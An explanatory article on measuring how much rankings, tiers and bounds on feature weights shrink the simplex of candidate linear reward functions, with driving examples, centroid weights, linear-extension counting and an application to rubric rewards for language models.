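# How much rankings and bounds on feature importance narrow the set of possible reward functions

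## What is the space of candidate reward functions, and how is its shrinking measured?

A reward function assigns higher numbers to better behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, relies on such a function to separate good attempts from bad ones. The function is easy to write down for a board game but hard for driving a car, because hardly anyone can say offhand how much speed they would give up for an extra metre of clearance. Researchers in robotics and AI therefore often try to learn the reward function from people, who may demonstrate the task, correct the machine or say which of two drives they prefer. People can also describe the reward function directly, for example by saying that distance to other cars matters more than speed, or at least twice as much. These statements are coarse, and most contain no numbers,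 but each one rules out some possible reward functions. Measuring how many requires a set of candidates and a way to express how much of that set a statement removes.

### A reward as a weighted sum

The usual simplification is a linear reward. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour that enters the reward, such as average speed, and a weight is the number that says how much one unit of the feature adds. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, here one drive, which the reward sees only as a list of feature totals φ₁, …, φₙ. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then

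R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ).

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a driving simulator with four features: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to other vehicles. The running example here uses four similar features: speed, lane keeping, distance to other cars and smoothness. Each is scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Decision analysts commonly interpret weights relative to such a scale. In *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016), for instance, a weight is the importance of moving from the worst level of an attribute to the best.

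Take two drives, A faster and B more cautious:

| | Speed (w₁) | Lane keeping (w₂) | Distance to other cars (w₃) | Smoothness (w₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Drive B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), drive A earns 0.52 and drive B earns 0.62, so a person with these weights prefers B.

Requiring the reward to be linear in the features excludes some reward functions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend this restriction with an argument from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early work on learning rewards, that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, if clearance matters a great deal up to ten metres and hardly at all beyond, the feature can be a curved function of the distance. This works only if someone has chosen the right curve.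 Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a mini-golf experiment in which users gave scores to eight targets. The best shots under any linear reward lay near the corners of the area the robot could reach, so the linear model kept proposing shots at the edge. After 15 questions, a more flexible model with no fixed formula predicted the users' preferences significantly better. When a person's preferences do not fit a weighted sum of the features, the true reward is not among the candidates, so narrowing the set cannot find it.

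### Why the candidates fit on a simplex

Multiplying the four weights by ten raises drive A's total to 5.2 and drive B's to 6.2, so B is still ahead. Multiplying the weights by any positive number c multiplies every trajectory's total by c, so the order of any two trajectories doesn't change. Preferences between trajectories can therefore determine the proportions of the weights but not their overall size, and (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) and (2, 2, 4, 2) count as the same candidate.

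Researchers pick a standard size for the weights to avoid counting candidates twice, but they differ in which one they pick. Bıyık and Sadigh confine the weights to a ball of radius one. Shi and Knox place them on the surface of the unit sphere. Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Preference Programming*, a review of decision methods that work with incomplete information, require non-negative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the weight simplex, and it is the space of candidates from here on. Excluding negative weights is harmless only if the designer knows whether more or less of each feature is better. Shi and Knox set the same condition for starting their algorithm from a non-negative box, and they use a box that includes negative values when that condition fails. If the signs are unknown, the space is larger and the figures change.

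With two features, the simplex is a line segment with all the weight on speed at one end and all of it on lane keeping at the other. With three features, leaving out smoothness, it is an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents a driver who cares about only one feature. Speed has weight zero along the side opposite its corner, and its weight rises in proportion to the distance from that side. The centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Including smoothness adds a fourth corner and turns the triangle into a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, which contains all the candidates for the full driving example. The tetrahedron has three dimensions because any three weights determine the fourth.

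### Answers as cuts

Suppose the person says that she prefers drive B. Subtract A's feature totals from B's to get the difference vector, (−0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Her answer means that the weights, applied to this vector, give a positive result. After multiplying by ten, that is

w₂ + 3w₃ + w₄ ≥ 3w₁.

This is a linear inequality. Its boundary is a flat plane through the tetrahedron, and her answer discards everything on one side of it.

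Statements about the weights themselves take the same form:

- "Distance matters more than speed" is w₃ ≥ w₁.
- A full ranking, say distance, lane keeping, smoothness, speed, is the chain w₃ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₄ ≥ w₁, which is three inequalities. A partial order uses only some of the possible pairs.
- "Distance deserves at least 40% of the total weight" is w₃ ≥ 0.4.
- "Distance matters at least twice as much as speed" is w₃ ≥ 2w₁.

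Salo and Hämäläinen reproduce a longer taxonomy, which also includes rankings with a minimum gap and rankings of the differences between weights. Every entry is a linear constraint. They also mention ordinal statements that do not reduce to a single set of inequalities, such as "the most important feature is either speed or lane keeping." In the three-feature triangle, the weights (0.52, 0, 0.48) and (0, 0.52, 0.48) both satisfy this statement, but their midpoint, (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), makes distance the most important feature. The remaining region is therefore not convex, but it consists of two adjoining pieces whose sizes can still be measured and added.

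The feasible region is the set of weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. When all the answers are linear inequalities, the region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out for trajectory choices. The paper also considers a finer kind of answer, in which the user moves a slider to show how strongly she prefers one trajectory. Without noise, an intermediate slider position gives an equation instead of an inequality, which reduces the region to a flat slice with no volume. Volume is therefore a poor measure for exact answers, but it works well for coarse ones, where ties between weights do not affect it because they also occupy slices with no volume.

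### Share kept and bits

The share kept is the volume of the feasible region after an answer divided by its volume before (or area, for three features). When she prefers drive B, the plane cuts one corner off the tetrahedron, the one where speed has all the weight. To find the volume of that corner, we need the fraction of the way along each of its three edges at which the plane crosses. On the edge towards lane keeping, the weights are (1 − t, t, 0, 0), and the two sides of the inequality are equal when t = 3(1 − t), so t = 3/4. The crossing is also at 3/4 on the edge towards smoothness, and at 1/2 on the edge towards distance. The corner's volume, as a fraction of the whole, is the product of the three, 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/32, so the share kept is 23/32, or about 72%. If she had preferred drive A, only the corner would have remained, and the share kept would have been 9/32.

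These volumes can be treated as probabilities if people answer without error and the prior is uniform, meaning that before any answer, equal volumes of the simplex are equally likely to contain the true weights. The share of the volume that remains after an answer is then the probability that a randomly drawn person would have given that answer. A uniform prior is common when nothing is known about the weights, but *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) objects that compatible weights need not be equally probable, and instead infers a distribution from the person's stated preferences.

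Most regions have volumes that are harder to calculate than that of a cut-off corner, so people estimate them by sampling. For four weights, *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) starts with three random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted in ascending order. If they are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.85, the gaps from 0 to 1 are 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15, and these form one random weight vector. After drawing 10,000 such vectors and discarding those that violate the answer, the fraction that remains estimates the share of the space kept. For the preference for drive B, about 7,200 vectors would remain. When the region is tiny, nearly every draw is discarded, and methods that move around inside the region work better, such as the hit-and-run algorithm that Arcidiacono and colleagues mention. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*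 (2026) instead uses a grid on a disk of possible rewards and reports the proportion of grid points that satisfy every constraint. Some layouts of its test environment narrowed the reward to a thin wedge, while others left a large region. This depended more on the directions of the feature differences than on the amount of feedback, which is a reason to measure regions instead of counting answers.

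Shares become awkward once they are small, so it helps to convert them into bits:

bits = −log₂(share kept).

Each bit halves the region, so two bits leave a quarter of it and ten leave about a thousandth. The preference for drive B provides 0.48 bits, and the opposite answer would have provided 1.83.

Bits show differences in the size of the remaining region more clearly than the percentage removed does. A full ranking of four weights leaves 1/24 of the simplex, because the 24 possible orders divide it equally, while five perfect halvings leave 1/32. The ranking therefore leaves a region a third larger, but the percentages removed are close, at 95.8% and 96.9%. In bits, the reductions are 4.58 and 5. Percentages become harder to compare as the region shrinks. Ten halvings remove 99.9% and twenty remove 99.9999%, although the second region is a thousand times smaller than the first.

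### Adding up several answers

Bits are also convenient because they add where shares multiply, but only if we measure each share within the region left by the earlier answers. In the triangle for speed, lane keeping and distance, "Distance outweighs lane keeping" cuts along the line from the speed corner to the middle of the opposite side and keeps half. "Lane keeping outweighs speed", taken alone, also keeps half. Together they keep a sixth rather than a quarter, because the second answer keeps only a third of the region left by the first.

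The three lines from the corners to the middles of the opposite sides divide the triangle into six small triangles of equal area, one for each order of the three weights. The statement that distance outweighs lane keeping leaves three of the six. Lane keeping also outweighs speed in only one of those three, so the second statement keeps a third of the remaining region, which is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the whole triangle. It keeps less than half because someone who puts distance above lane keeping probably gives lane keeping a low weight, which makes it less likely to outweigh speed. A third statement, "distance outweighs speed", removes nothing more because it follows from the other two. It is worth zero bits here, though it would have been worth one bit on its own.

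So how much information an answer gives depends on when it arrives. If the statement about distance and speed comes second, it keeps two of the three remaining small triangles and gives 0.58 bits. "Lane keeping outweighs speed" then comes last and gives 1 bit, instead of the 1.58 it gave in second place. The total is 2.58 bits in either order.

### Two literatures

Decision analysis, the field that helps people choose between options that have conflicting merits, has worked with incomplete information about weights for decades. *Multiple‐attribute decision making with partial information* (Charnetski and Soland, 1978) turned ordinal statements about weights into a region of feasible weight vectors, computed the fraction of that region where each action was best, and recommended the action with the largest fraction. Salo and Hämäläinen give the practical motive: exact weights can be prohibitively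 expensive to obtain, and a decision may not need them. *Learning about preferences in electronic negotiations* (Vetschera, 2009) came closer to the way volume is used here, with indices for how much negotiators can infer about each other's preferences.

Reward learning in robotics and AI used similar geometry but asked people a different kind of question. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people pairs of trajectories and chose each pair so that the answer would remove as much volume as possible from the space of weights. Such comparisons have remained the standard question, partly because people find it hard to demonstrate a task well on a complicated robot. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead applies the measure to demonstrations that a robot gives a person.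 The person guesses the robot's weights, and a demonstration is more informative the smaller the area of weights it leaves possible. Comparisons remain standard, but each one, as Bıyık notes, carries little information. In Bıyık and Sadigh's user study, where the reward had four weights, ten people answered 150 such questions, and about 70 were enough for the simulated car to drive safely and sensibly.

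## How much of the space does a full ranking of the weights leave?

A full ranking of n weights leaves exactly 1/n! of the space, where n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is the number of possible orders. For four weights, that is 1/24. A short symmetry argument proves the rule. Calculating the volume directly takes longer but also gives the shape of the region, which matters because a region can lose nearly all its volume and still contain very different drivers.

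### Proof by symmetry

Suppose one person ranks the features in the order distance, lane keeping, smoothness, speed, and another gives the same order with distance and speed swapped. Swapping those two weights turns any vector that fits the first ranking into one that fits the second. For example, a weight of 0.4 on distance and 0.1 on speed becomes 0.1 on distance and 0.4 on speed, while lane keeping stays at 0.3 and smoothness at 0.2. The swap reflects the tetrahedron in the plane where the two weights are equal, so the regions for the two rankings are mirror images, with the same side lengths and volume.

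A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, so all 24 regions are congruent. Every weight vector without ties lies in exactly one region, and the vectors with ties take up no volume. Each region therefore fills 1/24 of the total volume, and the same reasoning gives 1/n! for n features.

This argument works for the uniform prior because that prior treats all features alike. Any other prior that does so, and that gives exact ties probability zero, also makes every ranking equally likely. A prior under which distance probably matters most instead makes rankings with distance on top more likely.

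### Proof by determinant

For the calculation it helps to renumber the features by rank, so that w₁ now belongs to distance, w₂ to lane keeping, w₃ to smoothness and w₄ to speed. The weights in the example are then (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). We can build them in layers. All four features receive 0.1 each, which uses 0.4 of the total. The top three receive another 0.1 each, which uses 0.3, the top two another 0.1 each, which uses 0.2, and distance alone receives the last 0.1. Written as a sum:

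(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) = 0.1 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) + 0.4 × (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

Any ranked vector splits up in this way. The layer that the top k features share uses

uₖ = k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)

of the total, with wₙ₊₁ set to 0. The weights follow the ranking exactly when none of these amounts is negative, and the amounts always sum to 1. So (u₁, …, uₙ) is itself a point of a weight simplex, and the ranked region is a smaller simplex with corners (1, 0, …, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0) and so on up to (1/n, …, 1/n). In the tetrahedron these are a corner, the middle of an edge, the centre of a face and the centre of the whole solid. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, reaches such corners by another route, which he takes from Carrizosa and colleagues (1995): write the inequalities as a matrix, invert it, and rescale each column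 of the inverse to sum to 1.

The matrix that turns the layers u into the weights w has the four corners as its columns:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| w₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The determinant of a matrix is the factor by which it multiplies volumes. All the entries below the diagonal are zero here, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal, 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24. This factor applies to four-dimensional volumes, but the tetrahedron has only three dimensions. We can join the tetrahedron and the ranked region to the origin to make two four-dimensional pyramids. The pyramids have the same height, because both bases lie where the weights sum to 1, so the ratio of their bases is also 1/24. With n features, the diagonal runs from 1 to 1/n and the product is 1/n!.

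Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, state the same map in terms of probability, for voters with random weights. If we draw u uniformly from the whole simplex, the resulting w has the same distribution as a uniform draw sorted from largest to smallest. We can therefore sample the ranked region by drawing a weight vector uniformly, sorting it, and assigning its entries to the features in ranked order, with the largest going to the top feature. With ten features, discarding the draws that violate the ranking instead of sorting them would keep only about one in 3.6 million.

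### How the figure grows

| Features (n) | Orders (n!) | Share kept | Bits | Bits added by the nth feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.17% | 4.58 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.833% | 6.91 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.139% | 9.49 | 2.58 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0198% | 12.30 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00248% | 15.30 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.000276% | 18.47 | 3.17 |
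| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000276% | 21.79 | 3.32 |

The last column explains the growth. Someone who has already ranked three features can put a fourth in any of four places: at the top, at the bottom or in one of the two gaps. By symmetry the four places are equally likely, so placing the feature gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The tenth feature has ten possible places and gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A full ranking therefore gives log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 + … + log₂ n bits, which grows roughly like n log₂ n. This total more than triples when the number of features goes from five to ten.

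For ten features, the approximation n log₂ n gives 33.2 bits, well above the true 21.79, because most of the terms in the sum log₂ 1 + … + log₂ n are smaller than the last one. Subtracting 1.44n removes most of the excess when n is large. For ten features it gives 18.8, about 3 bits too low, because it leaves out a term that grows only with the logarithm of n.

### What the ranking leaves open

The remaining region still contains very different sets of weights. The largest weight can be anywhere from 1/n to 1, and the k-th largest, for any k above 1, can be from 0 to 1/k. The upper limit is 1/k because k weights are at least as large as the k-th, counting itself, and their sum cannot exceed 1. In the driving example, distance can have 25% to 100% of the total weight, lane keeping up to 50%, smoothness up to 33%, and speed up to 25%.

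At one corner, only distance counts, and at another, all four features count equally. A ranking without ties excludes exact equality, but it allows both (0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247) and (0.997, 0.002, 0.0007, 0.0003). Two people with these weights would give the same ranking but could prefer different drives. Suppose one drive scores 0.8 on distance and 0.2 on each other feature, and a second scores 0.6 on all four. The person with nearly equal weights prefers the second drive, by 0.6 to about 0.35, while the person who cares almost only about distance prefers the first, by about 0.8 to 0.6.

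A full ranking shortens the longest distance within the region much less than it reduces the volume. In the full simplex, the longest distance is between any two corners and is √2, or 1.41, however many features there are. In the ranked region, the squared distance between the corner where the top j features share the weight equally and the corner where the top k do (j smaller than k) is 1/j − 1/k. This is largest between the corner where one feature has all the weight and the corner where all n features have equal weight, which are √(1 − 1/n) apart. With four features, the ranking divides the volume by 24 but shortens the longest distance by only 39%, to 0.87. With ten features, it divides the volume by 3.6 million but shortens the longest distance by only 33%, to 0.95.

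The region has little volume but is still long because it is thin. Its four corners run in order from all the weight on distance to equal weights. The three steps between them are 0.71, 0.41 and 0.29 long, and each is at right angles to the other two. The volume is a sixth of their product, or 1/72, against 1/3 for the whole tetrahedron, so the ratio is again 1/24. The shorter steps make the product much smaller but have little effect on the end-to-end distance. With ten features there are nine steps, the last only 0.11 long. For the same reason, 21.79 bits about ten weights does not mean a more precise answer than 4.58 bits about four. Each figure is relative to its own starting space, and the region for ten weights is slightly longer from end to end.

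Near-equal weights and near-total dominance by one weight each occupy little of the ranked region, so both are rare if the uniform prior is right. Based on the density that Boratyn and colleagues derive for the largest of four weights, the top weight exceeds 0.5 in exactly half of the region, but it exceeds 0.9 in only 0.4% and falls below 0.3 in only 0.8%. With ten features, the top weight exceeds 0.5 in only 2% of the region.

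Between the extremes, the ranking doesn't show where the large drops in importance come. Olson's *The Centroid Extension to AHP* reuses an example about choosing a computer store from Thomas Saaty's work on the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that derives weights from judgements of how many times more important one criterion is than another. The weights were 0.366 for service, 0.281 for selection and 0.218 for price, followed by 0.049, 0.030, 0.029 and 0.027 for the other four criteria. Price had more than four times the weight of the next criterion, while the last three were almost level. When the weights are split into layers, about half of the total goes to the layer that the top three criteria share. Nobody could have worked this out from the order alone, because a steady decline would give the same order.

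### The centre of the region

Someone who needs a single weight vector can take the centre of the region. The centre of a simplex is the average of its corners:

| Corner | Distance | Lane keeping | Smoothness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance takes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two share equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Top three share equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All four share equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
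| **Average** | **0.521** | **0.271** | **0.146** | **0.063** |

Distance, for instance, receives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 25/48, or 0.521. In general, the feature in place i has weight 1/k at every corner where the top k features share the total, provided k is at least i, and zero at the other corners. Its average is therefore

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

Decision analysts call these the rank-order-centroid weights. Under the uniform prior, they are also the average weights of all the people who would give this ranking. They decline steeply. Distance has 8.3 times the weight of speed here, and with ten features the top weight (0.293) is 29 times the bottom one (0.01). Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) note in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* that some people find this decline too steep.

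The centre also depends on how the random weights are generated, even when every feature is treated alike. Danielson and Ekenberg compare two methods. Drawing the weights uniformly from the simplex leads to the centroid weights. Drawing each weight independently between 0 and 1 and then dividing by the sum leads to a centre very close to the rank-sum weights, which fall in equal steps and are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for four features. Each ranking of four features has probability 1/24 under either method, but the average weight of the top feature is 0.52 under the first and about 0.40 under the second. Danielson and Ekenberg point out that we cannot know which method better describes a given person.

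### Where the formula came from

Llamazares credits the rank-order-centroid weights to Barron (1992), as does Danielson's (2023) survey of formulas that turn rankings into weights, *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*. Olson traces the idea further back, to Solymosi and Dombi's *A method for determining the weights of criteria* (1986), and adds that Rietveld developed the same technique independently in 1989. Solymosi and Dombi intended a person to keep stating which criteria matter more until the centre of the remaining region looked acceptable. Olson replaced this with a single ranking of all the criteria and gave the formula for a ranking without ties.

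Probability theorists had the formula even earlier, from studying randomly broken sticks. Breaking a stick of length 1 at n − 1 random points gives a random weight vector, just as the gaps between sorted random numbers do, and the average length of the i-th longest piece is the i-th centroid weight. *On the Lengths of the Pieces of a Stick Broken at Random* (Holst, 1980) proves this result and lists an exercise that Whitworth published in 1897 among the earlier work on how the lengths vary.

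Holst's proof explains the sum of fractions another way, using random waiting times, which behave like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail by chance and never wear out. Suppose four bulbs each last a year on average. The first failure takes a quarter of a year on average. The next takes another third of a year, because only three bulbs are left, and the one after that takes another half. The last bulb then burns for another year, so the longest lifetime averages 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 25/12 years. The four lifetimes together average four years. Because each bulb's share of the total doesn't depend on the total, the longest lifetime's average share is 25/12 ÷ 4 = 0.521, the same weight that distance receives.

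Ecologists use the formula too. *Functional Roles Affect Diversity-Succession Relationships for Boreal Beetles* attributes it to MacArthur (1957) and includes it among the models fitted to counts of beetle species. There the stick is a pool of resources that the species divide, and the formula predicts how many individuals belong to the most common species, the second most common, and so on. Boratyn and colleagues arrived at the formula again for voting weights, and note that their distribution for the k-th largest weight also follows from older results on random intervals.

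None of these derivations shows that the centre is close to what a particular person wants, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found centroid weights more accurate than other rank-based formulas, but in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* a different formula came closest to weights that real people had given.

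## How much does an incomplete ranking leave?

An incomplete ranking of n features leaves a share of the space equal to the number of full rankings that agree with it, divided by n!. Suppose a person says only that distance to other cars matters more than speed and more than lane keeping. With four features, the tetrahedron divides into 24 pieces of equal volume, one for each order of the weights. Distance comes ahead of both speed and lane keeping in 8 of the 24, so 1/3 of the space is left.

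These statements form a partial order, and mathematicians call each full ranking that agrees with them a linear extension of it. If there are e linear extensions, then

share kept = e/n!.

Stanley's *Two Poset Polytopes* (1986) proves the same formula for a different space, where each of the n numbers lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is not fixed ("poset" is short for partially ordered set). One of its proofs also cuts the region into pieces of volume 1/n!, one for each linear extension. The share is therefore the same under both methods of drawing random weights that Danielson and Ekenberg compared. In decision analysis, Salo and Punkka's *Rank Inclusion in Criteria Hierarchies* (2005) uses the same ratio to measure how much a person's statements about importance narrow the weights.

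### What common answers are worth

For many common answers, a short formula replaces the count. In the table, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n, and the examples use k = 2.

| Answer | Share kept | Bits, 4 features | Bits, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature outweighs another | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The top feature | 1/n | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| The top k features, in any order | 1/C(n, k) | 2.58 | 4.81 |
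| The top feature and the bottom one | 1/(n(n − 1)) | 3.58 | 5.81 |
| The top k features, in order | (n − k)!/n! | 3.58 | 5.81 |
| Tiers of sizes g₁, g₂, … | g₁! × g₂! × …/n! | 3.58 (tiers of 1, 2, 1) | 9.13 (tiers of 2, 3, 3) |
| A full ranking | 1/n! | 4.58 | 15.30 |

Naming the top and bottom features narrows the ranking as much as naming the top two in order, because either answer fixes the places of two features and leaves the order of the others open. The first comparison of two features gives one bit however long the list is, but naming the top feature of n gives more as the list grows, because it settles n − 1 pairs.

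Naming the top k of n features without ordering them narrows the space most when k is about half of n. For ten features, Salo and Punkka calculate that naming the most important one leaves 10% of the space, while naming the top five leaves 0.4% (1/252). A person who sorts ten features into a more important five and a less important five supplies almost 8 bits, over a third of the 21.79 bits in a full ranking, without comparing any two features in the same group.

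### Tiers and rubric labels

When someone sorts features into tiers, every feature in a higher tier outweighs every feature in a lower one, but the order inside each tier stays open. With eight features in tiers of 2, 3 and 3, the top tier has 2! = 2 possible orders and the other tiers have 3! = 6 each. That leaves 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 of the 40,320 full rankings, or 1 in 560, so the tiers provide 9.13 bits of information. The order inside the tiers accounts for the other 6.17 bits of a full ranking.

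No other split of eight criteria into three tiers gives more information. Tiers of 1, 1 and 6 give 5.81 bits, and calling all eight criteria essential gives none.

Some recent methods for training language models use labels of this kind. They reward a response according to a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a particular prompt, and a second language model judges which criteria the response meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions and label each item "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall" (a mistake to avoid). In one version of the method, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This division makes the weights sum to 1, so they are a point in the weight simplex. *V-Rubrics* (2026) scales its positive weights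 in the same way.

One of the sample rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Suppose the labels mean that every essential item outweighs every important one, and every important item outweighs the optional one. Then only 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 of the 720 possible orders of these six items remain, so the labels narrow the space to 1/60 of its original size, a reduction of 5.91 bits. The pitfall doesn't change this figure, because its label doesn't rank it against the other items.

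The labels also leave open how much more an essential item counts than an optional one. Gunjal and colleagues chose the numbers by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.9 for pitfall, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. For eight criteria in tiers of 2, 3 and 3, we can compare these numbers with the centre of the region that the labels leave, which we find by averaging the centroid weights within each tier:

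| | Each essential item | Each important item | Each optional item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers set by hand | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Centre of the region | 27.7% | 11.4% | 3.4% |

Both sets of weights fit the labels, but they can rank two responses differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the standard weighted sum lets a response make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easier ones. Under the hand-set weights, meeting two important criteria (28%) more than makes up for missing an essential one (20%). At the centre of the region, it doesn't, because two important criteria are worth 22.8% and an essential one 27.7%. The labels also allow weights so close to equal that two optional criteria outweigh an essential one.

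Some methods therefore give "essential" a stronger meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. *V-Rubrics* similarly withholds credit from a response with a confirmed pitfall. Responses that fail an essential criterion all tie at zero, however well they do on the others. A weighted sum with positive weights would still score them differently, so a reward with such a rule is outside the simplex, and the share kept does not apply to it.

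It is also unclear how much the labels help in training. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained without them scored 38.8% on a test of medical conversations, while one trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%.

### Why the shares do not simply multiply

As in the three-feature triangle, "distance outweighs lane keeping" and "distance outweighs speed" each keep half of the space. Together they keep 1/3, not the 1/4 they would keep if they were independent. This is because someone who puts distance above lane keeping probably gives distance a high weight, which makes it more likely to outweigh speed too.

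When two statements compare four different features and there are no earlier answers, the fractions they keep multiply. "Distance outweighs speed" and "lane keeping outweighs smoothness" each keep half of the possible reward functions, so together they keep exactly 1/4, because the order of one pair gives no information about the order of the other.

Earlier answers change the figures, but two statements that rank the same feature higher still overlap. If the person has already said that smoothness outweighs lane keeping, 12 rankings remain. Distance outweighs lane keeping in 8 of them and outweighs speed in 6. If these two statements were independent, 12 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 4 rankings would satisfy both, but 5 do.

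This is an instance of the XYZ inequality. If a partial order leaves the order of three features x, y and z entirely open, then "x outweighs y" and "x outweighs z" together keep a share of the remaining region at least as large as the product of their separate shares. Chan and Pak (2023) credit the conjecture to Ivan Rival and Bill Sands and the proof to Shepp (1982) in their survey, *Linear extensions of finite posets*. Fishburn later showed that the two sides are never equal. Adding the separate bits of two such answers therefore overestimates the information they give together.

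There is still a product formula when the statements form a tree. Suppose distance outweighs lane keeping and speed, and lane keeping outweighs smoothness. If we draw the heavier features higher up, no feature has more than one other directly above it. The branch of a feature consists of the feature itself and everything below it. Here the branch of distance has four features, that of lane keeping has two, and the other two features have branches of one. The share kept is 1 divided by the product of the branch sizes:

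1/(4 × 2 × 1 × 1) = 1/8.

The formula works because each feature must be the heaviest in its own branch. Distance is the heaviest of the four features with probability 1/4. Lane keeping outweighs smoothness with probability 1/2, and knowing that distance is on top does not change this. In a full ranking the branches have sizes n, n − 1, …, 1, so the formula again gives 1/n!. The formula also covers several separate trees, as well as inverted trees, where each feature has at most one other directly below it and branches are counted upward.

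For other partial orders, the formula underestimates the share, a result that Chan and Pak attribute to Björner and Wachs. In the example that leaves 5 rankings, smoothness outweighs lane keeping, and distance outweighs both lane keeping and speed. Lane keeping has two features directly above it, so the order is not a tree. The branches of distance and smoothness have sizes 3 and 2, so the formula gives 1/6, or 4 of the 24 rankings instead of 5.

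### Counting the rankings

When no formula applies, someone has to count the rankings that agree. Going through all of them is easy for four features, but twenty features have about 2.4 quintillion rankings. A faster method fills the places from the top and keeps track only of which features it has placed, not of their order:

1. Start with the empty set, which counts as one way.
2. Consider each set of features that could fill the top places. For every feature in the set, the set must also contain all the features that outweigh it.
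3. Find the features that could come last within the set, which are those that outweigh no other member.
4. Remove each of these in turn, look up the number of ways for the smaller set that remains, and add the numbers.
5. Move on to larger sets until the set contains every feature.

For the example with smoothness above lane keeping and distance above both lane keeping and speed, the count goes as follows:

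| Features in the top places | Possible last feature | Ways |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Distance | Distance | 1 |
| Smoothness | Smoothness | 1 |
| Distance, smoothness | Either | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Distance, speed | Speed | 1 |
| Distance, smoothness, lane keeping | Lane keeping | 2 |
| Distance, smoothness, speed | Speed or smoothness | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| All four | Lane keeping or speed | 3 + 2 = 5 |

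The share kept is 5/24, a reduction of 2.26 bits. The method saves work by using one entry for both orders of distance and smoothness, since their order doesn't affect how the remaining places can be filled.

With n features there are at most 2ⁿ sets, and each needs at most n additions. Kangas, Hankala and colleagues (2016), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets*, give n × 2ⁿ as the order of growth for exact counting in general. Ten features need up to about 10,000 steps, and twenty features, the length of the longest rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, need up to about 21 million. A computer can do either quickly, but fifty features could need 56 quadrillion steps.

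A fast method for counting the linear extensions of every partial order is unlikely to exist. Brightwell and Winkler (1991) proved in *Counting linear extensions* that this problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution is easy to check. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true. It shows that a fast way to count linear extensions would also give a fast way to count all the ways to make such a formula true.

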